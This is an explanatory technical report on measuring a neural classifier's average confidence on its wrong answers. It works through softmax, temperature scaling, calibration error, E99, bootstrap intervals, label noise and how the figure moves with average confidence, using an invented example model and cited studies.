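# Measuring a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers, and reading it against average confidence

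## What a classifier's confidence is and why confident errors matter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan to a diagnosis. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which output a number between 0 and 1 with each answer that engineers read as confidence in that answer. Safety evaluators worry most about wrong answers with high confidence, because a larger system often has only that number to use when deciding whether to act on an answer or request help. Evaluators therefore report the average confidence of a network's wrong answers. Comparing two networks by this average is difficult because of how the confidence number is produced.

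### From raw scores to a confidence

For each input the network computes one raw score per class (engineers call these scores logits). A raw score can be any size, including negative, so a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by the sum of them all. With three classes, the share of the first is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)),

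where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the raw scores. Suppose a car's camera feeds an image to a network with three classes, and the scores come out as 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest share, pedestrian, is the network's answer. Its share, 0.67, is the network's confidence, written c.

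This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 0.67 is the chance that the answer is right. The exponential also grows fast, so a modest change in the scores can change the confidence a lot. Raising the score for "pedestrian" to 4 and leaving the others unchanged raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many high-confidence answers to this property. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

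Confidence is still informative. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones across image, text and speech tasks. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that softmax confidence was far better than guessing at detecting inputs of a kind absent from the training data, and that methods designed for this purpose typically did only a little better.

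Engineers can also change the confidence after training. They divide every raw score by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. The car example at three temperatures looks like this:

| Class | Raw score | Share at T = 0.5 | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

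A temperature above 1 brings the shares closer together and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the reverse. At very high temperatures, each of the three shares approaches one third. But dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order, so "pedestrian" keeps the largest share, and the network gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, at every temperature.

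### Accuracy, average confidence and calibration

Accuracy (a) is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and the error rate (e) is the share it gets wrong. Average confidence (μ) is the mean of c over all test inputs, including those it gets wrong. For example, a network might classify 100 test inputs, with confidence 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.6 on the other 50. If it gets 40 of the first group and 30 of the second right, its accuracy is 70/100 = 0.70 and its average confidence is 0.75, so it is slightly overconfident overall.

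Real networks can be much further off, in either direction. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites an image network with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. That example comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made overconfidence a standard complaint about deep learning. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found them underconfident. So a reader can't assume that a network is overconfident or that it is underconfident.

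Calibration is a stricter test than comparing two averages. It requires confidence to match accuracy at every level, so that among answers given with confidence c, a share c is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The network with 100 answers above is calibrated at 0.6, where 30 of 50 answers are right, but not at 0.9, where 40 of 50 are right.

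A reliability diagram groups a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The example network has one point on the diagonal (confidence 0.6, accuracy 0.6) and one below it (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.8). The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences alongside it.

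Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

For the example network, ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.05. The absolute value keeps underconfidence in one bin from cancelling overconfidence in another. If 35 of the 50 answers at 0.6 were right, accuracy would rise to 0.75 and match the average confidence. But ECE would rise to 0.10, because the network would be underconfident in the first bin and still overconfident in the second.

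Because ECE uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. The overconfident network that Bai and colleagues cite has an ECE of 0.150 in Guo and colleagues' results. This matches the gap between its average confidence of 87% and its accuracy of 72%, as expected if its confidence is too high in every bin. ConvNeXt has an ECE of 0.094 in Hekler and colleagues' test, but its confidence is too low. Its accuracy in that test is 86.2%, so if its confidence is too low in every bin, its average confidence is about 77%.

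Adjusting the temperature T is a simple way to correct a network's confidence without changing its answers. Guo and colleagues choose the T that best fits a set of held-out labelled examples, a procedure they call temperature scaling. This cut the ECE of their overconfident network from 0.150 to 0.023. Hekler and colleagues used the same procedure to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, presumably with a T below 1, since its confidence had to go up.

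### How a confident error gets past the check

Whether a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.6 or 0.9 matters because of what happens after the network answers.

Guo and colleagues say that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and that a diagnostic system should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Researchers call this a reject option, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on it back to 1970. In the simplest version, someone sets a confidence threshold. The system acts on answers at or above the threshold and leaves the rest to a fallback, often a person.

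If such a system uses the network with 100 answers and a threshold of 0.8, the 50 answers at 0.6 go to a human reviewer, and a careful reviewer can correct all 20 errors among them. The system acts on the 50 answers at 0.9 without review, and ten of those are wrong. Nobody checks these ten errors because the system uses their misleading confidence to decide which answers need review. Had their confidence been 0.6, they would have gone to the reviewer too.

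Hendrycks and Gimpel say classifiers like this "fail silently", and they worry about wrong diagnoses that no one flags. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, make the same point about vision systems that accept confident answers automatically. They also give one reason why confidence may not reflect signs of trouble. In one widely used image network, the layer just before the raw scores describes each image with 768 numbers, and the confidence calculation reduces these to one. Around any image, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions leave the confidence nearly unchanged. An image can therefore produce unusual internal features while the confidence stays high.

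High confidence can discourage people from checking an answer even without a formal threshold. Bai and colleagues point out that people often take confidence as an estimate of accuracy, and they warn that this is dangerous in medicine and driving. A doctor who sees 0.97 next to a diagnosis has less reason to check it.

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tests a non-generative model on several sets of questions. Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest from 85.2% to 97.1% in biology and from 63.4% to 78.9% in computer security, so using a fallback when confidence is low is well worth doing. But some confident answers were still wrong, and the error rate varied widely between question sets. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 3.9% were wrong in biology, 7.5% in computer security and 38.1% on scientific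 literature, though the last figure rests on only 21 answers and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 59%.

Text-generating models also make confident errors. *Entropy* measures how widely a model's probability spreads over possible answers, so low entropy corresponds to high confidence. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a "confidently wrong" regime, in which language models give false answers with low entropy. When one such model answered biomedical questions, the rate of false answers was well above the strict target that a threshold had been tuned to meet.

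### Why good calibration is not enough

If a classifier were calibrated, its answers at 0.9 confidence would be right nine times in ten, so an operator would at least know the risk. But the operator would still know little about how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Consider a classifier that is right on 80 of 100 inputs and attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. All 100 answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero and the calibration is perfect. But the 20 errors have the same confidence as the 80 right answers, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold at 0.7 lets all 20 errors through, and a threshold at 0.9 sends all 100 answers to the reviewer. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) gives a two-class version, in which a classifier always outputs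 0.5 on a task with equal numbers in each class.

Ordinary reporting often misses this problem, as Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They replaced all of a popular image network's confidences with one constant, its accuracy on a separate set of images. This lowered its ECE from 0.094 to 0.002, whereas temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the answers had not changed. A table listing accuracy and ECE, as many papers do, would rank the useless constant confidence first. The problem did show up in another standard score, negative log-likelihood, which penalises a network for giving the true class a low probability and which more than doubled.

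Other calibration measures share ECE's weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no forecasts, always predicting the overall average scores at least as well as honest, varied forecasts on the calibration measures known before that paper.

### A figure for the errors themselves

An evaluator who cares about silent failures therefore needs a measure of confidence in wrong answers. The obvious one is the classifier's average confidence on only the inputs it misclassifies, which this report calls misplaced confidence. As early as 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported values of 86% for their classifier of handwritten digits, 80% for one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and 66% for one that sorted them into a hundred.

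The digit classifier, which had the highest figure, got 1.69% of its test inputs wrong, while the hundred-class classifier, which had the lowest, got 20.7% wrong. The tasks differ, so the figures don't rank the networks, but they show that a classifier can have a low figure and still make many errors. *CropCop* (2026) presents a plant disease classifier whose deployment version gave 82 wrong answers with confidence above 0.95, 18 of them above 0.99. The paper warns against comparing these counts directly with the reference model's, because the reference model has had its temperature adjusted and its confidences are distributed differently.

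The same doubt applies to average confidence on errors. If two networks are given the same test, and this average is 0.73 for network X and 0.84 for network Y, it is unclear whether X is safer.

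## Defining and computing confidence on wrong answers

To compare networks X and Y, an evaluator first needs an exact definition of the figure. Misplaced confidence is the expected confidence of an answer, given that the answer is wrong:

m0 = E[c | wrong].

Here E means the average and the vertical bar means "given that". A companion figure for right answers is E[1 − c | right], the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1 when the network is right. It equals 1 − m1, where m1 is the mean confidence on right answers.

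*Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification* (Mund, Triebel and Cremers, 2015) calls a classifier's average confidence on its errors "overconfidence" and its average uncertainty on its right answers "underconfidence". Both measures come from work on robots that learn to recognise objects with little help from people. The system requests a label from a person when its confidence about an object is low, then retrains on the new labels. If it is highly confident in a wrong answer, it makes no request, so the object is left out of the retraining. Underconfidence does less harm, but it wastes the person's time on objects that the system already classifies correctly.

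Mund and colleagues also proposed a training method to reduce overconfidence. On one data set, it lowered overconfidence from 0.148 to 0.090. But confidence also fell on the right answers, though by less, and they point out that more uncertainty in general is enough to reduce overconfidence. The doubt about comparing X with Y therefore dates from when the measure was defined.

Wenger and colleagues kept the names "overconfidence" and "underconfidence", took the largest class score as the confidence, and proved a theorem that links the pair to calibration error. An example in their supplement shows why the word "overconfidence" misleads. In it, one class has a true probability of 0.75 for every input, and no classifier can remove the remaining uncertainty. A classifier that always reports 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, yet its "overconfidence" is 0.75 and its "underconfidence" is 0.25. A classifier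 that always reports 0.90 scores 0.90 and 0.10. In this example, lowering either figure raises the other, so a high m0 doesn't prove a fault, and zero isn't the target. With softmax confidence, m0 can't reach zero, because the larger of two class scores is always at least 0.5.

### Computing it, with Model A as the example

The computation needs only a labelled test set and the network's outputs.

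1. Run the network on labelled inputs that played no part in its training or in the choice of its temperature. Save the chosen class and the confidence c for each input.
2. Compare each chosen class with the label, and sort the inputs into right and wrong.
3. Work out the error rate e from the two counts.
4. Average c over the wrong answers to get m0, and over the right answers to get m1.
5. Check that a × m1 + e × m0 equals the average confidence μ over all inputs. If it doesn't, some inputs have gone missing or into the wrong group.

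If the network makes no errors, m0 has no value, and the evaluator should write "undefined" instead of 0.

Model A is an invented classifier for a two-class task. It answers 10,000 test inputs and uses only two levels of confidence, which keeps the arithmetic short:

| Confidence | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
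| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The steps give these figures:

- accuracy a = 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90, so e = 0.10
- misplaced confidence m0 = (200 × 0.99 + 800 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 0.838
- confidence when right m1 = (7,800 × 0.99 + 1,200 × 0.80) / 9,000 = 0.965
- average confidence μ = (8,000 × 0.99 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.952
- misplaced confidence per input e × m0 = 0.10 × 0.838 = 0.084

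Model A is somewhat overconfident, since its average confidence is 0.052 above its accuracy. The confidence gap, m1 − m0, is 0.127, so its confidence carries some information about its errors.

### What the mean hides

Model A's m0 is 0.838, but most of its errors have a confidence of 0.80, and the other 200 are at 0.99. Another classifier could have the same m0 by making 1,000 errors with a confidence of 0.838 each. If the system acts on answers at 0.90 or above, it acts on 200 of Model A's errors and none of the other classifier's. If the threshold is 0.82, it still acts on 200 of Model A's errors, but on all 1,000 of the other classifier's.

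Real errors vary in confidence as well. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a network to sort retinal scans into three diseases and a normal class. It misclassified 543 of 10,933 test scans. The paper shows four of these errors, with confidences of 0.94, 0.73, 0.57 and 0.54. Only the first would pass a threshold of 0.90, which can't be seen from their mean of 0.69.

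An upper quantile directly describes the high-confidence errors, which are the most dangerous. For the 90th percentile, the evaluator sorts the errors by confidence and finds the value that 90% of them don't exceed. For Model A, this is 0.99. However, quantiles can change sharply between nearby percentiles. Model A's 79th percentile is 0.80 and its 81st is 0.99, so the choice of percentile determines whether the result reflects the most confident errors.

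*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018) introduces a measure for the same purpose, E99, which is the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 0.99. In a well-calibrated classifier, it should be below 1%. Model A has 200 errors among 8,000 such answers, so its E99 is 2.5%.

Li and Hoiem found that E99 was much higher on inputs unlike a network's training data. They trained a network to recognise gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59. E99 was 0.47% on new faces in that age range and 6.0%, about 13 times as high, on younger and older faces. For a network trained to tell cats from dogs, E99 was 0.39% on familiar breeds and 5.3% on unfamiliar ones.

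E99 is the share of confident answers that are wrong, while m0 is the average confidence of the wrong answers. Model A's 200 confident errors make up 2.5% of its answers at 0.99 and 20% of its errors, and they occur on 2% of all its inputs. An operator judging a single answer at 0.99 needs the 2.5% figure, while one estimating how many confident errors to expect in a day's work needs the 2% figure.

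But E99 leaves out Model A's 800 errors at 0.80, and it is undefined for a classifier whose confidence never reaches 0.99. E99 also depends on the temperature. When Li and Hoiem applied temperature scaling to the gender network, E99 on the unfamiliar ages fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, although the network still got the same 14.7% of those faces wrong. An evaluator who knows the system's threshold can use it in place of 0.99, so that the measure becomes the error rate among the answers the system will act on.

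### Largest share, margin or entropy

The largest softmax share can serve as the confidence, but so can other scores. Sherifi and colleagues also plot the margin, the difference between the largest share and the second largest. Mund and colleagues used two other scores. The first divides the entropy by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts the result from 1. The second is 1 minus the ratio of the second-largest share to the largest.

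These scores can rank answers differently by confidence. For example, a classifier might give two answers, P and Q, in a ten-class task. In answer P, the top two classes have shares of 0.50 and 0.49, and the other eight split the remaining 0.01 evenly. In answer Q, the top class has 0.50 and the other nine have about 0.056 each.

| Score | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
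| Margin | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 1 − normalised entropy | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The largest share doesn't distinguish P from Q. Q is more confident by the margin because its winning class has no close rival, while P is more confident by entropy because it rules out eight classes. The margin suits a task in which the main difficulty is telling a class from one close rival. In the retinal network, 176 of the 543 errors were scans of abnormal blood vessel growth that it labelled as drusen, which are small deposits in the eye. Entropy suits a task in which the number of classes that remain possible matters.

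In a two-class task, the scores always rank answers in the same order, since each can be computed from c alone (the margin, for instance, is 2c − 1), but their averages differ a lot. The average over Model A's 1,000 errors is 0.838 with the largest share, 0.798 with the ratio, 0.676 with the margin and 0.406 with entropy. So figures from different papers may not be on the same scale. Mund and colleagues' overconfidence values lie between 0.09 and 0.31, far below the 0.66 to 0.86 that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for their image networks, but the two sets use different scores, so comparing them doesn't show which classifiers were better.

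Changing the score rarely helps when a classifier is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried detecting errors with a score close to entropy, and the results were similar to those from the largest share. *A^3Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two photographs of dogs. A network labels one correctly with a confidence of 0.980 and calls the other a cat with a confidence of 0.971. The Gini index, an uncertainty score that uses all the shares, is 0.040 for the first and 0.057 for the second, so both answers look safe. When one share is close to 1, the others are close to 0, and every score computed from them is close to its extreme. Wei and colleagues therefore look for additional evidence by running the network on altered copies of the same image.

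The best measure of confidence is usually the score that the deployed system compares with its threshold. In most systems this is the largest softmax probability, which is also the easiest score to find in published results.

### The chosen class or the true class

An evaluator could instead measure 1 minus the probability the network gave the true class. In the car example from the previous section, the network chose "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.67 and gave "cyclist" 0.24 and "empty road" 0.09. This measure is 0.76 if the object was really a cyclist and 0.91 if the road was empty, while the confidence in the chosen class is 0.67 in both cases.

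When a classifier gives a wrong answer with confidence c, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c, so one minus the true class's probability is at least c. With two classes these quantities are equal, so Model A's figure is 0.838 by either measure.

Many standard scores use the true class. Li and Hoiem report a version of the Brier score that squares one minus the probability given to the true class, averages over all inputs and takes the square root. They also report negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit, so one confident error can outweigh hundreds of confident correct answers. To limit this effect, they set a minimum probability of 0.001. Even then, a single error can add 6.9 to the sum, while a correct answer given a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01.

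The true class's share matters when a person sees more than the top answer. Sherifi and colleagues found errors in which the chosen class had a share between 0.5 and 0.8 and the true class had less than 0.3. If the true disease has a share of 0.29, it is probably second on the list, and a doctor who sees both names has a chance of catching the mistake. But a threshold is applied to the confidence in the chosen class, without knowing the true class, so confidence in the chosen class is the better basis for a figure about silent failures.

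### Per error or per input

m0 ignores how many errors there are. Misplaced confidence per input, e × m0, includes them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show how differently the two behave:

| Task | Error rate | m0 | e × m0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.015 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.039 |
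| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.088 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.137 |

The digit classifier has the worst m0 but the best figure per input, e × m0. The advantage of e × m0 is that every additional error raises it, whereas additional errors at low confidence lower m0. Its drawback is that it mostly repeats the error rate. Across these five tasks the error rate varies by a factor of 12 and m0 by a factor of only 1.6, so e × m0 rises almost in step with the error rate. In a two-class task m0 lies between 0.5 and 1, which further limits how much confidence can affect the product.

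Publishing both m0 and e avoids the problem, because readers can calculate the product from them but can't recover m0 from the product alone.

### How many errors the figure needs

A test set of 10,000 inputs sounds large, but m0 is an average over the errors, and there may be few of them. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured value and the value that an unlimited test set would give, is

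standard error = s / √n,

where n is the number of errors and s is the standard deviation of their confidences. For Model A, 20% of the errors lie 0.152 above the mean of 0.838 and 80% lie 0.038 below it. That gives

s = √(0.2 × 0.152² + 0.8 × 0.038²) = 0.076.

With 1,000 errors, the standard error is 0.076 / √1,000 = 0.0024, and a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side of the mean) runs from 0.833 to 0.843. A network with 99.5% accuracy would make 50 errors on the same test. If its confidence on those errors had the same spread, the standard error would be 0.011 and the interval would be 0.042 wide, about fifteen times as wide as the 95% interval for its error rate (0.0028).

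More accurate networks make fewer errors, so their values of m0, the mean confidence on wrong answers, are less certain. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier made 169 errors on 10,000 images, and they report a mean confidence of 0.86 on those errors but no spread. The uncertainty can still be bounded, because confidences between 1/K and 1 (where K is the number of classes) with a mean of m0 can't have a standard deviation above √((1 − m0)(m0 − 1/K)). For the digits this is 0.33, so the standard error of the mean is at most 0.33 / √169 = 0.025.

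Sampling error alone may not explain the difference between X (0.73) and Y (0.84). If each figure came from 50 separate errors with Model A's spread, the standard error of the difference would be 0.015, and the 0.11 difference would be about seven times that.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The evaluator draws 10,000 inputs at random, with replacement, from the 10,000 in the test set, computes m0 on this sample, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing from the whole test set, not just the errors, lets the number of errors vary as it would in a new test, so the same draws also give intervals for E99 and e × m0. To compare two networks, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and records the difference each time, because an input that is hard for one network is often hard for the other.

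The bootstrap can't produce a confidence that never occurred in the test. If none of 50 errors reached 0.99, every draw will show none, although up to about 6% of the network's errors could be that confident. Both the bootstrap and the formula also assume that the inputs are independent. Scans from one patient resemble each other, and the retinal collection has many more scans than patients, so an evaluator should draw whole patients instead of single scans. The interval accounts only for the choice of test inputs, but training the same network again can also change m0. Mund and colleagues averaged over 100 runs and Li and Hoiem ran most of their methods ten times, while Sherifi and colleagues trained their network once and warn that their results are point estimates.

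### Wrong labels in the test set

More test data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. If someone has labelled a clear photograph of a dog as a cat, a good network predicts "dog" with high confidence, and the evaluation counts a confident error. Wrong labels on easy inputs therefore tend to produce errors at the top of the confidence range, where they distort m0 and E99 the most.

Suppose that 50 of Model A's 200 errors at 0.99 are really right answers with wrong labels. That is only 0.5% of the test set. Without them, Model A has 950 errors, and

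m0 = (150 × 0.99 + 800 × 0.80) / 950 = 0.830.

The change from 0.838 is more than three times the standard error, and the bootstrap would not reveal it because every draw reuses the same wrong labels. E99 falls further, from 2.5% to 1.9%. The effect grows as networks improve, because they make fewer real errors while the wrong labels remain. One wrong label in 200 among the confident answers could account for all of Li and Hoiem's E99 of 0.47% on familiar faces.

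Wrong labels can also hide errors, because the evaluation counts an answer as right when the network makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the input. An evaluator who rechecks only the confident errors will find right answers that were counted as wrong but miss wrong answers that were counted as right, so the corrections can only make the network look better. A fairer check adds a random sample of confident answers that the evaluation counted as right and gives both groups to reviewers who see neither the network's answer nor the original label.

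## Why the figure moves with average confidence

Clean labels and plenty of errors make m0 precise, but two networks can still differ on it for a reason unrelated to their mistakes. Anything that lowers a network's confidence on every test example also lowers it on the ones the network gets wrong. A few lines of algebra separate this effect from the one evaluators care about.

### Splitting average confidence

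Suppose the test has N inputs. The network gets aN of them right with a mean confidence of m1, so these answers contribute aN × m1 to the total confidence. The eN wrong answers contribute eN × m0. Dividing the total by N gives the average confidence:

μ = a × m1 + e × m0.

Since e = 1 − a, the right-hand side equals m0 + a × (m1 − m0). Moving the last term to the other side gives

m0 = μ − a × (m1 − m0).

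Misplaced confidence therefore equals average confidence minus a separation term, which is the accuracy times the confidence gap. The gap is zero if the network is, on average, as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. For Model A, the separation term is 0.90 × 0.127 = 0.114, so misplaced confidence is 0.952 − 0.114 = 0.838, which matches the direct calculation.

So m0 can fall because average confidence falls or because the separation term grows. Two hypothetical changes to Model A show the difference. A uniform cut lowers the confidence of every answer by 0.10. A targeted cut lowers the confidence of only the wrong answers by 0.10 and adds the total amount removed to the 1,200 right answers with confidence 0.80, which rise to 0.883.

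| | μ | m1 | m0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.838 | 0.127 |
| After the uniform cut | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.738 | 0.127 |
| After the targeted cut | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.738 | 0.238 |

Both changes lower m0 to 0.738. The uniform cut leaves the confidence exactly as useful for finding errors as before, while the targeted cut nearly doubles the gap. An evaluator who sees only m0 can't tell which change was made.

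The identity holds for every classifier by arithmetic alone, so it doesn't prove that average confidence moves m0 in practice. We could equally write m0 as m1 minus the gap. Changing the temperature is a better test, because it changes the average confidence while keeping every answer the same.

### Model A at three temperatures

In a two-class task, the confidence alone is enough to compute the effect of temperature. An answer with confidence c has odds of c / (1 − c), and dividing the raw scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. An answer at 0.99 has odds of 99. At T = 2 the odds become √99 = 9.95, and the confidence becomes 9.95 / 10.95 = 0.909. Applying this calculation to both of Model A's confidence levels gives the following results.

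| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the 8,000 surer answers | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.759 |
| Confidence of the 2,000 other answers | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| Average confidence μ | 0.952 | 0.860 | 0.725 |
| Misplaced confidence m0 | 0.838 | 0.715 | 0.620 |
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ECE | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.175 |

From T = 1 to T = 4, m0 falls by more than 0.2, although the 1,000 mistakes and the order of answers by confidence stay the same. Calibration gets worse, because at T = 4 the more confident answers are 97.5% accurate but have a confidence of only 0.759. If T rises further, m0 and μ both approach 0.5.

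Lower confidence lets fewer errors pass a fixed threshold, but this isn't a real safety gain because an operator can get the same effect by moving the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the system acts on 200 of Model A's errors at T = 1 and on none at T = 4. But at T = 4 it acts on no answers at all, because no confidence reaches 0.90. An operator who wants that much caution can have it at T = 1 by raising the threshold above 0.99. An operator who finds the system useless at T = 4 will lower the threshold to, say, 0.70, which brings back the 8,000 more confident answers along with the same 200 errors.

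Small changes in temperature also change m0. At a temperature of about 1.8, Model A's m0 is 0.73. Networks X and Y from the earlier comparison, which had values of 0.73 and 0.84, could therefore be the same network at two temperatures.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, mention a more extreme rescaling that raises each confidence to the power 1,000. A confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.00004. Average confidence and m0 both drop almost to zero, but the answers stay in the same order, so the same ones would be sent for review.

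Only part of the fall in m0 in the table comes directly from μ. Between T = 1 and T = 2, μ drops by 0.092 and m0 by 0.123, because temperature also changes the gap. The separation term therefore depends on more than how well confidence ranks the answers, which matters for any correction built on it.

### What a calibrated classifier scores

Since m0 depends on average confidence, an evaluator needs to know what value would be reasonable. A natural standard is a perfectly calibrated classifier.

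For such a classifier, the accuracy equals the average confidence, so a = μ and e = 1 − μ. An answer with confidence c has a chance of 1 − c of being wrong. The confidence spent on errors, averaged over all inputs, is therefore the mean of c × (1 − c), and dividing it by the error rate gives m0:

m0 = E[c × (1 − c)] / (1 − μ) = (μ − E[c²]) / (1 − μ).

The variance of the confidence, Var(c), is E[c²] − μ². Substituting Var(c) + μ² for E[c²] turns the numerator into μ × (1 − μ) − Var(c), so

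m0 = μ − Var(c) / (1 − μ).

A calibrated version of Model A provides a check on the formula. It gives the same answers as Model A, but its two confidence levels equal their accuracies, 0.975 and 0.60. Its average confidence is 0.90, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.0225. The formula gives m0 = 0.90 − 0.0225 / 0.10 = 0.675. Averaging the confidence of the errors directly, 200 at 0.975 and 800 at 0.60, also gives 0.675.

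A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave Model A's answers would still have an average confidence of 0.675 on its mistakes. Model A's figure of 0.838 is 0.163 higher, and about a third of that excess (0.052) comes from its higher average confidence. The rest comes from a smaller separation term, because Model A's two confidence levels are closer together than the accuracies at those levels.

If a calibrated classifier gives every answer the same confidence, the variance is zero and m0 = μ. The earlier classifier that gives every answer 0.8 is an example. At the opposite extreme, a calibrated two-class classifier might be certain of 80% of its answers and give the rest a confidence of 0.5. All its errors are among the answers given 0.5, so m0 is 0.5. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the calibrated Model A's. A calibrated two-class classifier with that accuracy can have any m0 from 0.50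 to 0.90, depending on how much its confidence varies.

The upper end of that range is a general limit. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that a calibrated classifier's m0 can't exceed its accuracy. An m0 above the accuracy is therefore evidence of overconfidence, but an overconfident classifier can also have an m0 below its accuracy. Model A is overconfident at both its levels, and its m0 of 0.838 is below its accuracy of 0.90.

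The same limit applies to the older published figures. Even the highest m0 that Hendrycks and Gimpel found, 0.86 for handwritten digits, is compatible with perfect calibration, because that classifier's accuracy was 98.3%.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a stricter test, the calibrated size ratio. It is the sum of 1 / (1 − c) over the errors, divided by the number of all inputs. The result is 1 for a calibrated classifier and above 1 when errors have too much confidence for their number. The ratio reacts strongly to the most confident errors, since an error at 0.99 adds 100 to the sum while one at 0.80 adds only 5. For Model A it is (200 × 100 + 800 × 5) / 10,000 = 2.4, meaning that a calibrated classifier would need a test set 2.4 times as large to produce these errors by chance. The ratio detects the overconfidence that comparing m0 with accuracy misses, but a single error with a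 confidence extremely close to 1 can make it arbitrarily large.

### How calibration error limits the two averages

Calibration also ties m0 to the doubt that a classifier shows about its right answers. Wenger and colleagues state the link as a theorem:

|e × m0 − a × (1 − m1)| ≤ ECE.

Inside the bars, e × m0 is the misplaced confidence per input, and a × (1 − m1) is the doubt about right answers per input.

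1. Subtract a from both sides of μ = a × m1 + e × m0. This gives μ − a = e × m0 − a × (1 − m1), so the quantity inside the bars is just average confidence minus accuracy.
2. Group the answers by confidence. A group that holds a share w of all inputs, with confidence c and accuracy q, contributes w × (c − q) to μ − a. Adding up the groups gives the whole of μ − a.
3. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The absolute value of μ − a is therefore at most the sum of w × |c − q| over all groups, which is ECE.

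For Model A, e × m0 is 0.084 and a × (1 − m1) is 0.032, a difference of 0.052. Its ECE is also 0.052 (0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.20). The two values are equal because Model A is overconfident at both confidence levels, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel. At T = 2, the gaps partly cancel because the model is underconfident in its higher-confidence answers and overconfident in the others. The left side of the theorem falls to 0.040, while the ECE is 0.066.

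If calibration is perfect, ECE is zero and e × m0 must equal a × (1 − m1). Rearranged, this says that

m0 / (1 − m1) = a / e.

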